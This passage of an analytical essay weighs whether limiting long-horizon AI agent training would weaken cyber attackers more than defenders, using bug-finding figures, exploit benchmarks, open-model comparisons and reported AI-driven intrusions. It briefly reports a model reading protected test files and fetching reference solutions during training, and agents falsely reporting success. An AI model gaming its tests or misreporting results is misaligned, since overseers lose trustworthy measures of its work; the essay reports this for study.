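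By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed. The confirmed bugs include duplicates of earlier reports and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate suggests that the models seldom report flaws that don't exist, but it doesn't show how many of their reports are useful.

The models also overstate severity. Garrity found that, of the findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own programs, but the outside firms had also lowered many of the ratings in May.

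Some of the flaws would have been fixed without Glasswing. In at least 18 cases, the patch came out before Anthropic reported the flaw. Garrity also observes that almost none of the published flaws are under attack. Defenders may have fixed them in time, or attackers may have had no use for them, but the data don't show which. Glasswing has found thousands of real flaws, but how many break-ins it has prevented is unknown.

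### Companies that fix their own code

Results are much better where the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the program. Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that there were fewer false alarms than human testers produce. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

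*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for business customers, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, around 30 times the pace of patching in Anthropic's open-source reports. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't say how many companies took part or how serious the flaws were. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal process of private reporting.

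Shostack + Friends Blog takes a less favourable view of the same figures, arguing that if language models can be trusted to develop software, they ought to be writing patches that work, and they aren't. The wrong patches in the AI Cyber Challenge lend this some support. But Claude Security's customers used a publicly available model and still patched flaws quickly, so poor patches can't be the whole problem. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic also attaches a draft patch to its open-source reports when its tools have produced one. A company can pay an engineer who knows the program to correct a flawed draft that afternoon, but a volunteer maintaining an open-source project may have to fit the work around a day job.

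### The shortage of maintainers' time

Maintainers were short of time before Glasswing began. In January 2026 curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying for reports of flaws because people had submitted so many worthless ones generated with AI. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) found in March that maintainers of smaller projects feared the same would happen to them, and that they had fewer people and less money to cope.

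The reports have since improved, but their volume has become a problem. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers now face large numbers of relevant findings. The magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that messages to the security team of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to about 70. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

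Checking even a short list takes hours. In May, Stenberg received Mythos's analysis of curl, which listed five "confirmed" flaws. He and his colleagues spent several hours checking them and accepted only one. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The 45 reports that curl received in November came in a single email, which also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's model rated 44 of the reports low severity and one medium. Stenberg had asked for the scan and expects that someone else would otherwise have found and reported the same problems.

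When repair is the bottleneck, finding more flaws doesn't lead to more fixes. In simplified form,

flaws fixed per month = the smaller of V and C

where V is the number of real flaws that people report and C is the number maintainers have time to fix. Suppose a group of volunteers can fix 100 flaws a month. Older tools would give them 120 to work on and agents would give them 600, but they fix 100 in either case. The agents still help if the volunteers can pick out the worst 100 of the 600. They help much more if they write patches good enough to double C, because the volunteers then fix 200. But agents can also do harm. If checking a false report takes a quarter as long as fixing a real flaw, 200 false reports a month would use up half of the volunteers' time and cut the number of fixes to 50.

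Withholding security agents might prevent fewer fixes in volunteer projects than the thousands of findings suggest, at least until those projects have more people to make the fixes. Companies with paid engineers have more to lose, since they can act on what the agents find.

In October, when Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, it wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" them. In response, it launched OSS Scanner, which sends reports straight to maintainers who ask for them. This removes the delay at Anthropic but leaves the checking to the maintainers. In *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, a recommendation that excludes the most overloaded ones.

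Others are paying for more people. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Project Lightwell, which checks reports and writes patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the project has dealt with more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries since June. But IBM and Red Hat built the service for business customers, who often need fixes for old library versions that volunteers no longer support.

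Even with paid engineers, there is a final delay while companies install the patch. Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Lightwell, estimates in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. He has a service to sell, but if he is roughly right, attackers have about six weeks to use a flaw that somebody has already fixed.

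## How much of the security benefit depends on long-horizon training

Security agents have found thousands of real flaws, but if the agents were withheld, defenders would lose only the fixes that simpler systems could not have delivered. Nobody has measured that loss. No developer seems to have published two versions of a model that differ only in the length of their training tasks, so the evidence comes from models that differ in many ways. The evidence also varies from one part of a defender's work to another.

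That work has four steps:

1. Find the flaw, by choosing where to look in a large program and recognising the mistake there.
2. Prove that it is real, either with an input that crashes the program or with a working exploit.
3. Write a patch.
4. Check that the patch works, and decide which flaws deserve a maintainer's time first.

A model trained only on short tasks can manage a long step if the scaffold can split it into independent pieces. Searching 2,000 files may take days, but it is 2,000 separate jobs. An exploit is harder to divide because each stage has to work before anyone can attempt the next.

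Anthropic divided Mythos Preview's searches among many separate runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold in which the model rates each file by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, separate copies of the model examine one file each, and a final copy checks their reports. A thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000, or less than $20 each on average. Within a run, however, the model could read code, run the program, test hypotheses and revise them. Long-horizon training probably helps most with that kind of work.

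### Small models with good directions

In April 2026 Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, tested whether cheap models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with finding. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how he gave eight models the one function that contained a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, with some explanation of how the system used it. All eight recognised the flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one fully explained the subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester, points out that the question included a hint about the kind of mistake involved.

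Fort then showed six models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that calls both the vulnerable and the repaired code unsafe can't help defenders decide what to fix.

A week later, another security company, Semgrep, tried a harder version of the test. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file instead of the function, with eight attempts for each flaw. None of them found either flaw reliably. When Semgrep narrowed the task to the right function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, so much of the difficulty was in knowing where to look.

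A scaffold can supply some of that knowledge. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a workflow that divides code into chunks for the same two models. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts with this workflow, having failed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. GPT-5.4 still missed it every time. Vidoc and Semgrep already knew what they were looking for, which made their tests easier than the original discovery.

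Fort removed part of that advantage in a follow-up, *System Over Model*, which describes a scanner that never lets a model plan its own work. For each file, the scanner has a small model write a briefing on what the code does in one request, look for flaws in a second, and try to reject those flaws in several more. With GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range, the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw from the whole file in two of three attempts and never flagged the repaired version. Fort then ran it on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of candidates survived the automatic review. He examined the most promising 30 to 40 and reported several real bugs, some of which maintainers have confirmed. One, in networking code, was about 26 years old, though FreeBSD's security team had yet to decide how serious it was. All the model requests, including those for the benchmarks,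 cost less than $100 in total.

This is good evidence that a scaffold can replace a lot of long-horizon skill in finding flaws. But Fort says the scanner would probably miss many of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found earlier, and he doesn't claim it found the OpenBSD flaw. He also used coding assistants for the final review, and withholding autonomous agents might make those assistants worse.

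Fort argues that many adequate searchers who look everywhere will beat one brilliant searcher who has to guess where to look. Results in Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?*, an audit of the company's own benchmark, suggest a limit to this. In a program with 27 known flaws, an average scan by Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, found 16% of them. If every flaw had the same chance of discovery each time, five scans would find more than half:

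1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%

The five scans together found only 26%, because the model kept finding the same flaws. Using several different models may work better. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* describes a test on two programs in which four models together reported flaws in 53 categories, only two of which were reported by all four. Some of that variety may come from mistakes, because the counts include unconfirmed reports.

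### The scaffold against the model

Semgrep's main benchmark covers one common kind of flaw, in which a website shows a user somebody else's data because the code doesn't check who is asking. The flaw is a missing check rather than a suspicious command that a search could find, so the model has to work out who should be allowed to see what.

The benchmark measures precision, the share of a tool's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of the real flaws that it reports. It combines them in a single score called F1:

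F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A tool's F1 score is low if either its precision or its recall is low. Suppose a program has 25 flaws and a tool makes 12 reports, 9 of them correct. The tool's precision is 75% (9 of 12), its recall is 36% (9 of 25) and its F1 is 49%, somewhat below the plain average of 56%. A tool that reported only one flaw, correctly, would have perfect precision, but its recall would be 4% and its F1 only 8%.

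Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gives results from June, and Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) gives results from August:

| Model | June, general-purpose scaffold | June, Semgrep's scaffold | August, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | – | 27% |
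| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 66% |

In June, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with little more than a prompt, narrowly beat the best result from Anthropic's coding tool. That two-point lead deserves less weight than it has received, because GLM-5.2's score fell by 12 points when Semgrep reran the benchmark in August. Semgrep's scaffold, which lists the places where a web application accepts requests and points the model at each one, had a much larger effect, roughly tripling GPT-5.5's score and nearly doubling that of Opus 4.8. Semgrep concluded that the scaffold matters more than the model. The company sells the scaffold, and the June figures come from a single run on one kind of flaw, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

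By August that conclusion had become less secure. Opus 5 scored 66% with only a prompt, higher than either model had scored in June with a purpose-built scaffold.

None of this tests the effect of withholding, because the models on both sides of the comparison, including the open-weight ones, had probably been trained on long tasks. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, says that during training the model read protected test files and fetched reference solutions to raise its score, and did so more than its predecessor. Models tend to misbehave this way when developers reward the final result of work done with tools.

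DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge comes closer to the right comparison. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that the runner-up's system, which used models only for small jobs, found 28 flaws and patched 19. It sent more than 100,000 requests to language models for $21,100, or at most about 21 cents per request on average. Theori's system, which relied more on agents, evidently worked too, and it spent $151 for each point it scored, against the runner-up's $181.

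The contest shows that defenders can get a lot from models without letting them run long projects, but not how those models would have performed with less training. By the summer of 2025, developers were already using reinforcement learning widely for chatbots, coding and mathematics, so even mid-tier models had learned from rewards. Conventional fuzzing also did much of the searching for bugs.

### Twelve times as many flaws in Firefox

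The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Mozilla. In Firefox 148, it fixed 22 security flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. Two versions later, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, it fixed 271 that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, about 12 times as many. The number of high-severity flaws rose by a similar factor, about 13, from 14 of the 22 to 180 of the 271, according to daily.dev's *Behind the scenes hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

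But Mozilla changed its tooling as well as the model. The earlier search lasted two weeks and, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, covered nearly 6,000 files. Mozilla then built a scaffold on top of its existing fuzzing equipment. The scaffold could write test cases, run them, and dismiss suspected flaws that it couldn't reproduce. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* says the improvement came from both more capable models and better techniques for running them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says open-source projects mostly knew AI-written security reports as "unwanted slop" only months earlier.

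Anthropic's own tests allow a rough estimate of the model's share. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, then graded the worst crash each model caused on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the mildest level in 150 to 175 cases and the next level in about 100. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at those two levels, two to four times as many, depending on whether Opus's two counts overlap. If Firefox behaved similarly, the model would account for a factor of two to four in the twelvefold increase, and the scaffold, time and money for the remaining factor of three to six.

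Mythos Preview also cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. For the same money, a defender could have run the older model more often, though repeated scans bring diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that 21 organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Spending on searches rose sharply at the same time, so Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

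The data-transfer tool curl is a useful counterexample to Firefox, because other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly and Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort adds that AISLE's system later found six more flaws that Mythos Preview had missed. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the flaws received official identifiers. This suggests that a specialised scaffold helps more than a better model, at least on a small, heavily tested program. But AISLE's full system can use any commercial model, so its success doesn't show that short-task models would be enough.

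### Exploits, patches and judgement

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differ far more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave both models flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29. In the test on open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

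Independent benchmarks give similar results. Epoch AI combined about 15 of them, mostly tests of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months). On one of these benchmarks, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the most serious outcome for 16 to 18 of 41 known flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5.

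Most defenders don't need a working exploit, because a crash is usually enough to show that a bug is real. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, every one was genuine. Exploits help more with deciding what to fix first. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, whose reports Epoch AI cites, both noted that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into serious attacks, which helped them decide which of those flaws to fix.

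Patching is the step best suited to short tasks. By then the defender knows where the flaw is and has an input that triggers it, so a model can try a fix and test it within minutes. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Patch quality is the harder problem, since many patches in DARPA's contest were wrong despite passing every automatic test. Longer training against the same tests wouldn't obviously help, because wrong patches that passed would also be rewarded.

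Computers can rerun tests, but deciding which flaw reports matter takes judgement. In Semgrep's August results, most models were right about 70% to 90% of the time when they reported a flaw, but many found less than a quarter of the flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and prioritises better, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Where maintainers are already short of time, losing that advantage could prevent more fixes than finding fewer flaws would.

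### Where Mythos Preview's skills came from

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues call these skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They say the same improvements make the model better at patching flaws and at exploiting them.

If long-horizon training on ordinary programming is enough to produce strong security skills, a ban only on training models for security tasks would achieve little. A company could remove those tasks, keep rewarding its model for long software projects, and still end up with something like Mythos Preview. To prevent that, the law would also have to cover long-horizon training on ordinary programming, and everyone would then lose better coding agents too.

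Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account. "Not explicitly" is also compatible with training on ordinary coding tasks that happen to involve security bugs. But Z.ai reports something similar about GLM-5.3, whose cyber abilities grew faster than the company expected as it increased post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Neither company says how much of the improvement came from long tasks, though Anthropic's mention of autonomy makes it plausible that they contributed.

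### Would a limit hurt attackers more?

If exploits need long chains of steps and patches don't, a limit on the length of training tasks might weaken attack more than defence. Suppose that one mistake ruins a job, and that each step succeeds with probability q. The chance of completing n steps is then

P = qⁿ

Suppose long-horizon training raises q, the chance of completing each step, from 95% to 99%. The chance of completing a 5-step patch then rises by about a quarter, from 77% to 95%, while the chance of completing a 60-step exploit rises about twelvefold, from 5% to 55%. In this example, withholding the training would reduce attackers' success much more than defenders'.

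The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview fits this pattern, with a modest gain in crashes and a far larger one in exploits. GLM-5.3 fits it too, as Z.ai says the model more than doubled its predecessor's exploitation scores, while Semgrep found no improvement at detecting missing access checks (24% against 27%, which may be noise).

These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Opus 4.6 wrote almost no working exploits, so any real progress would produce a huge ratio. The models also differ in more than the length of their training tasks, and real agents can recover from mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

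Attackers can adapt as well. A skilled attacker could divide an exploit into short pieces and direct a model through them, just as a defender could with a search. A limit seems likely to do much more to stop people who lack those skills. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

### The missing experiment

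*How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* is the closest thing to a direct test. In it, Iozzo compared two Z.ai models, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, which have the same base model but different post-training. He asked them to find one well-known flaw in four versions of a program, including one deliberately made hard to read. GLM-5.1 matched Claude Opus 4.7, while GLM-5 did significantly worse. A good scaffold, which limited each round to four turns, closed most of the gap between the open-weight models and Opus.

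That gives some support to the view that scaffolds will replace long-horizon skill, but Iozzo tested only one famous flaw, and Z.ai may have changed many things besides the length of the training tasks.

A proper experiment would train several copies of one base model with the same amount of compute. One copy might learn only from tasks of up to 10 steps, another from tasks of up to 50, and a third from tasks of 400 or more. A fourth could learn from steps that an overseer approves. Researchers would then test every copy on unpublished security flaws, using the same scaffold and budget.

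They would need to score each step separately:

- For finding, the share of flaws found and the number of false reports.
- For proof, the share of those flaws that the model can trigger.
- For patches, the share that experts accept, not just the share that pass the tests.
- For checking, how often the model recognises repaired code as safe and agrees with experts about severity.

Small losses at each step could add up. In an invented example, the long-trained copy succeeds at the four steps 80%, 95%, 85% and 95% of the time, and the short-trained copy 70%, 90%, 80% and 90%. Multiplying the rates gives the share of flaws each copy deals with correctly, which is 61% for the long-trained copy and 45% for the short-trained one. Withholding would then lose about a quarter of the fixes, although no step's success rate fell by more than ten percentage points.

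The researchers should also score exploit writing, in a sealed environment, to test whether the limit weakens attack more than defence. Large developers have the models and computing power to run all of this. Z.ai has published its reinforcement-learning framework, so an outside group with enough money might be able to run a smaller version with an open base model.

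## Whether attackers would have the same agents anyway

A limit on long-horizon training would weaken attackers only if the developers who supply their models obeyed it. Attackers can already use open-weight models, the strongest of which come from Chinese companies that an American rule would not bind. The effect on attackers therefore depends on how far those models are behind the leading American ones, how much their developers rely on the American leaders, and who agrees to stop.

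### How far open models trail

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 tasks suited people with a technical background but little experience in security, and the hardest 8 required more than ten years of security experience. AISI also gave each model ten runs at a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The attack has 32 sequential steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

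| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | None (it did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates that GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, lagged by 4 to 7 months overall. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months.

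Both open models lagged further on the long attack, which is the kind of work that long-horizon training should improve most. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also treats the long attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer long tests.

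The open models were much cheaper. A full run at the long attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, though the extra runs wouldn't help much if the model got stuck in the same place every time.

A few months' lag can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every four months, a model that is m months behind can finish tasks only this fraction as long:

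fraction = 2^(−m/4)

That gives 50% for a lag of four months and about 30% for a lag of seven.

AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Its simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't adapt its tests to get the most out of them.

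### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Later tests partly answered the question AISI had left open. In a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July, reached step 17 of the long attack on average. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

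K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, it reached the most serious outcome for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which remain on for the public, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap for an ordinary criminal was therefore probably smaller than the gap in scores. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes K3 as much more reliable over long tasks than earlier open models, though it solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set.

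GLM-5.3 seems to have closed much of the gap with Mythos Preview in exploit writing. Its weights came out in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's own results on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56 in 410. A difference that small could easily be chance. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 produced an exploit from public information about two known flaws, with 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 of computing.

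Anthropic competes with open models and restricts its own, so it has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. ExploitBench also covers known flaws in only one program. Other tests showed a larger gap. The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. It also cites an estimate by the American standards institute NIST that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the leading American systems.

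Memorised code may also inflate some scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect a changed line, but it would not have that help with a company's private software. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the effect doesn't necessarily make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

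An October test by the security company Hacktron suggests that open models still fall short on some of the hardest work. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes how Hacktron asked models to adapt a working attack on PHP, the software behind a large share of websites, to a new target. The leading closed models did this within hours. None of the open models tested succeeded, though Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

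### What attackers have done with AI

The best-documented case is a series of break-ins that began on 25 September 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found a hacker's AI agents exposed on the internet and watched them work. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes how the agents tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into those of more than 100 companies. The hacker gave them fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, and Fagerland estimates that each cost about $50.

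Reuters identified the victims itself from records of the agents' activity. The farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating. Other victims didn't reply, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker had taken. The records and acknowledgements are strong evidence that agents carried out real break-ins, but the total of 100 comes mostly from the attacker's side, and agents sometimes falsely report success.

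*Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed an attack on the IT company ConnectWise to a group aligned with the Chinese state, and that ConnectWise's chief executive agreed. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. The group tried to get into the accounts of more than 2,250 Microsoft customers. Most attempts failed, but some gave it privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours.

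The group used ARTEX, a free scaffold for AI agents that a Chinese developer had published in July for authorised security tests. In November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX, the agentic AI framework* (2026) named six groups that had adopted it, including Chinese and North Korean state hackers. Microsoft is well placed to see such attacks, but outsiders can't check most of its evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* also links ARTEX to an attack that took European Commission systems offline. The Commission confirmed that the attack was AI-driven. Greig's *Microsoft* (2026) notes that The New York Times and NextGov reported a more serious allegation, still not publicly confirmed, that attackers had used ARTEX against the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies.

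ARTEX speeds up familiar attacks rather than introducing new ones, and it does little to conceal its activity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may not, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

The earliest well-known case depends more heavily on one company's word. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) relays the company's claim that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented passwords. Anthropic didn't name the victims. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports that one independent analyst,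 Michal Wozniak, dismissed the episode as exaggerated and called it advanced automation. Automation is enough to let one attacker do the work of several, so his objection matters less to the question of withholding agents than it might seem.

In other attacks, AI's role is mostly a guess. In October, attackers took over 24 firewalls through the flaws in PHP. Researchers found signs of AI-assisted tools but, according to Hacktron, had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* notes that people suspected AI in an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, but nobody had publicly confirmed its involvement.

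Attackers did all this with models that already exist. The hacker Fagerland watched seemed to be using both DeepSeek and Claude. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) summarises Microsoft's warning that no single provider can block ARTEX, because it works with almost any model, including altered ones without safeguards. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October, but copies are still circulating. A rule on future training could therefore do no more than stop attackers from putting a better model into the same scaffold.

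### Lambert's second thoughts

In early autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model Mythos had leaked in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and that little had changed more than a month after its release.

A run of serious flaws and break-ins followed, which some security experts called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, but he sees a big difference between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure going down. He also points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Epoch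 AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

A month was too short to test Lambert's original claim, because attackers need time to adopt a new model. The events of October don't clearly refute it either, since researchers, not criminals, announced many of the flaws, and no public evidence ties the best-documented break-ins to GLM-5.3. If he is right, defenders could probably get through a period with weaker agents than their attackers, though with some losses. The security argument against withholding would then be weaker but still have some force, because hospitals and small firms are less able to absorb those losses than technology companies.

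### What followers take from the leaders

If the leaders stopped, developers behind them would also lose some help. One source is distillation, in which a developer sends many tasks to a stronger model, records its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones.

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs can save a great deal of computing. Suppose a model succeeds at a four-hour task once in 1,000 attempts. With outcome rewards, its developer would need about 4,000 hours of runs, on average, for each success it could learn from. A stronger model that usually succeeds could supply an example in a single run. But the copy learns only from the outputs its developer can collect. If the public version of an American model refuses to write exploits, a developer can't collect exploits from it.

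It isn't clear how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They didn't prove it, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor exploit scores, which would make sense if K3 had learned from models that refuse exploit work.

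Z.ai also seems able to make rapid progress by itself. The company states in *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". It announced GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of difficult software projects. This shows how quickly a follower can improve a model without pretraining a new one, but it doesn't prove that Z.ai worked independently, because post-training can include answers copied from other models.

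Followers also learn from methods that the leaders publish. If the leaders held back, they would publish fewer new methods, but the old ones would remain available. Attackers benefit more directly when they get access to the leaders' models under false pretences or with stolen accounts. Attackers used Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign, in the break-ins Fagerland watched, and in an attack on South Korean financial firms that the security company CrowdStrike linked to ARTEX, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*. If Anthropic stopped training agents, such attackers would still have the current Claude but would never get a better one.

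The effect of losing this help would be delayed. Followers could go on copying the leaders' last models until they caught up, and only then would they have to advance alone. In simplified form, the time until followers are x months of progress ahead of the leaders' last models is

T = L + x / (1 − s)

where L is today's lag in months and s is the share of the followers' progress that depends on new work by the leaders. Suppose L is 5 months, and x is 12. If followers don't depend on the leaders at all, they get there in 17 months. If half of their progress depends on the leaders, they need 29 months, and if four-fifths does, they need 65. Nobody has measured s, so restraint by the leaders would slow attackers by an unknown amount.

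### Who stops, and what defenders would lack

Suppose restraint begins on 1 January 2027. The developers taking part release their last agents that day and keep them in service, and open models are 4 to 7 months behind those agents.

| | One leading American firm stops | All leading American firms stop | All states with large computing capacity stop |
|---|---|---|---|
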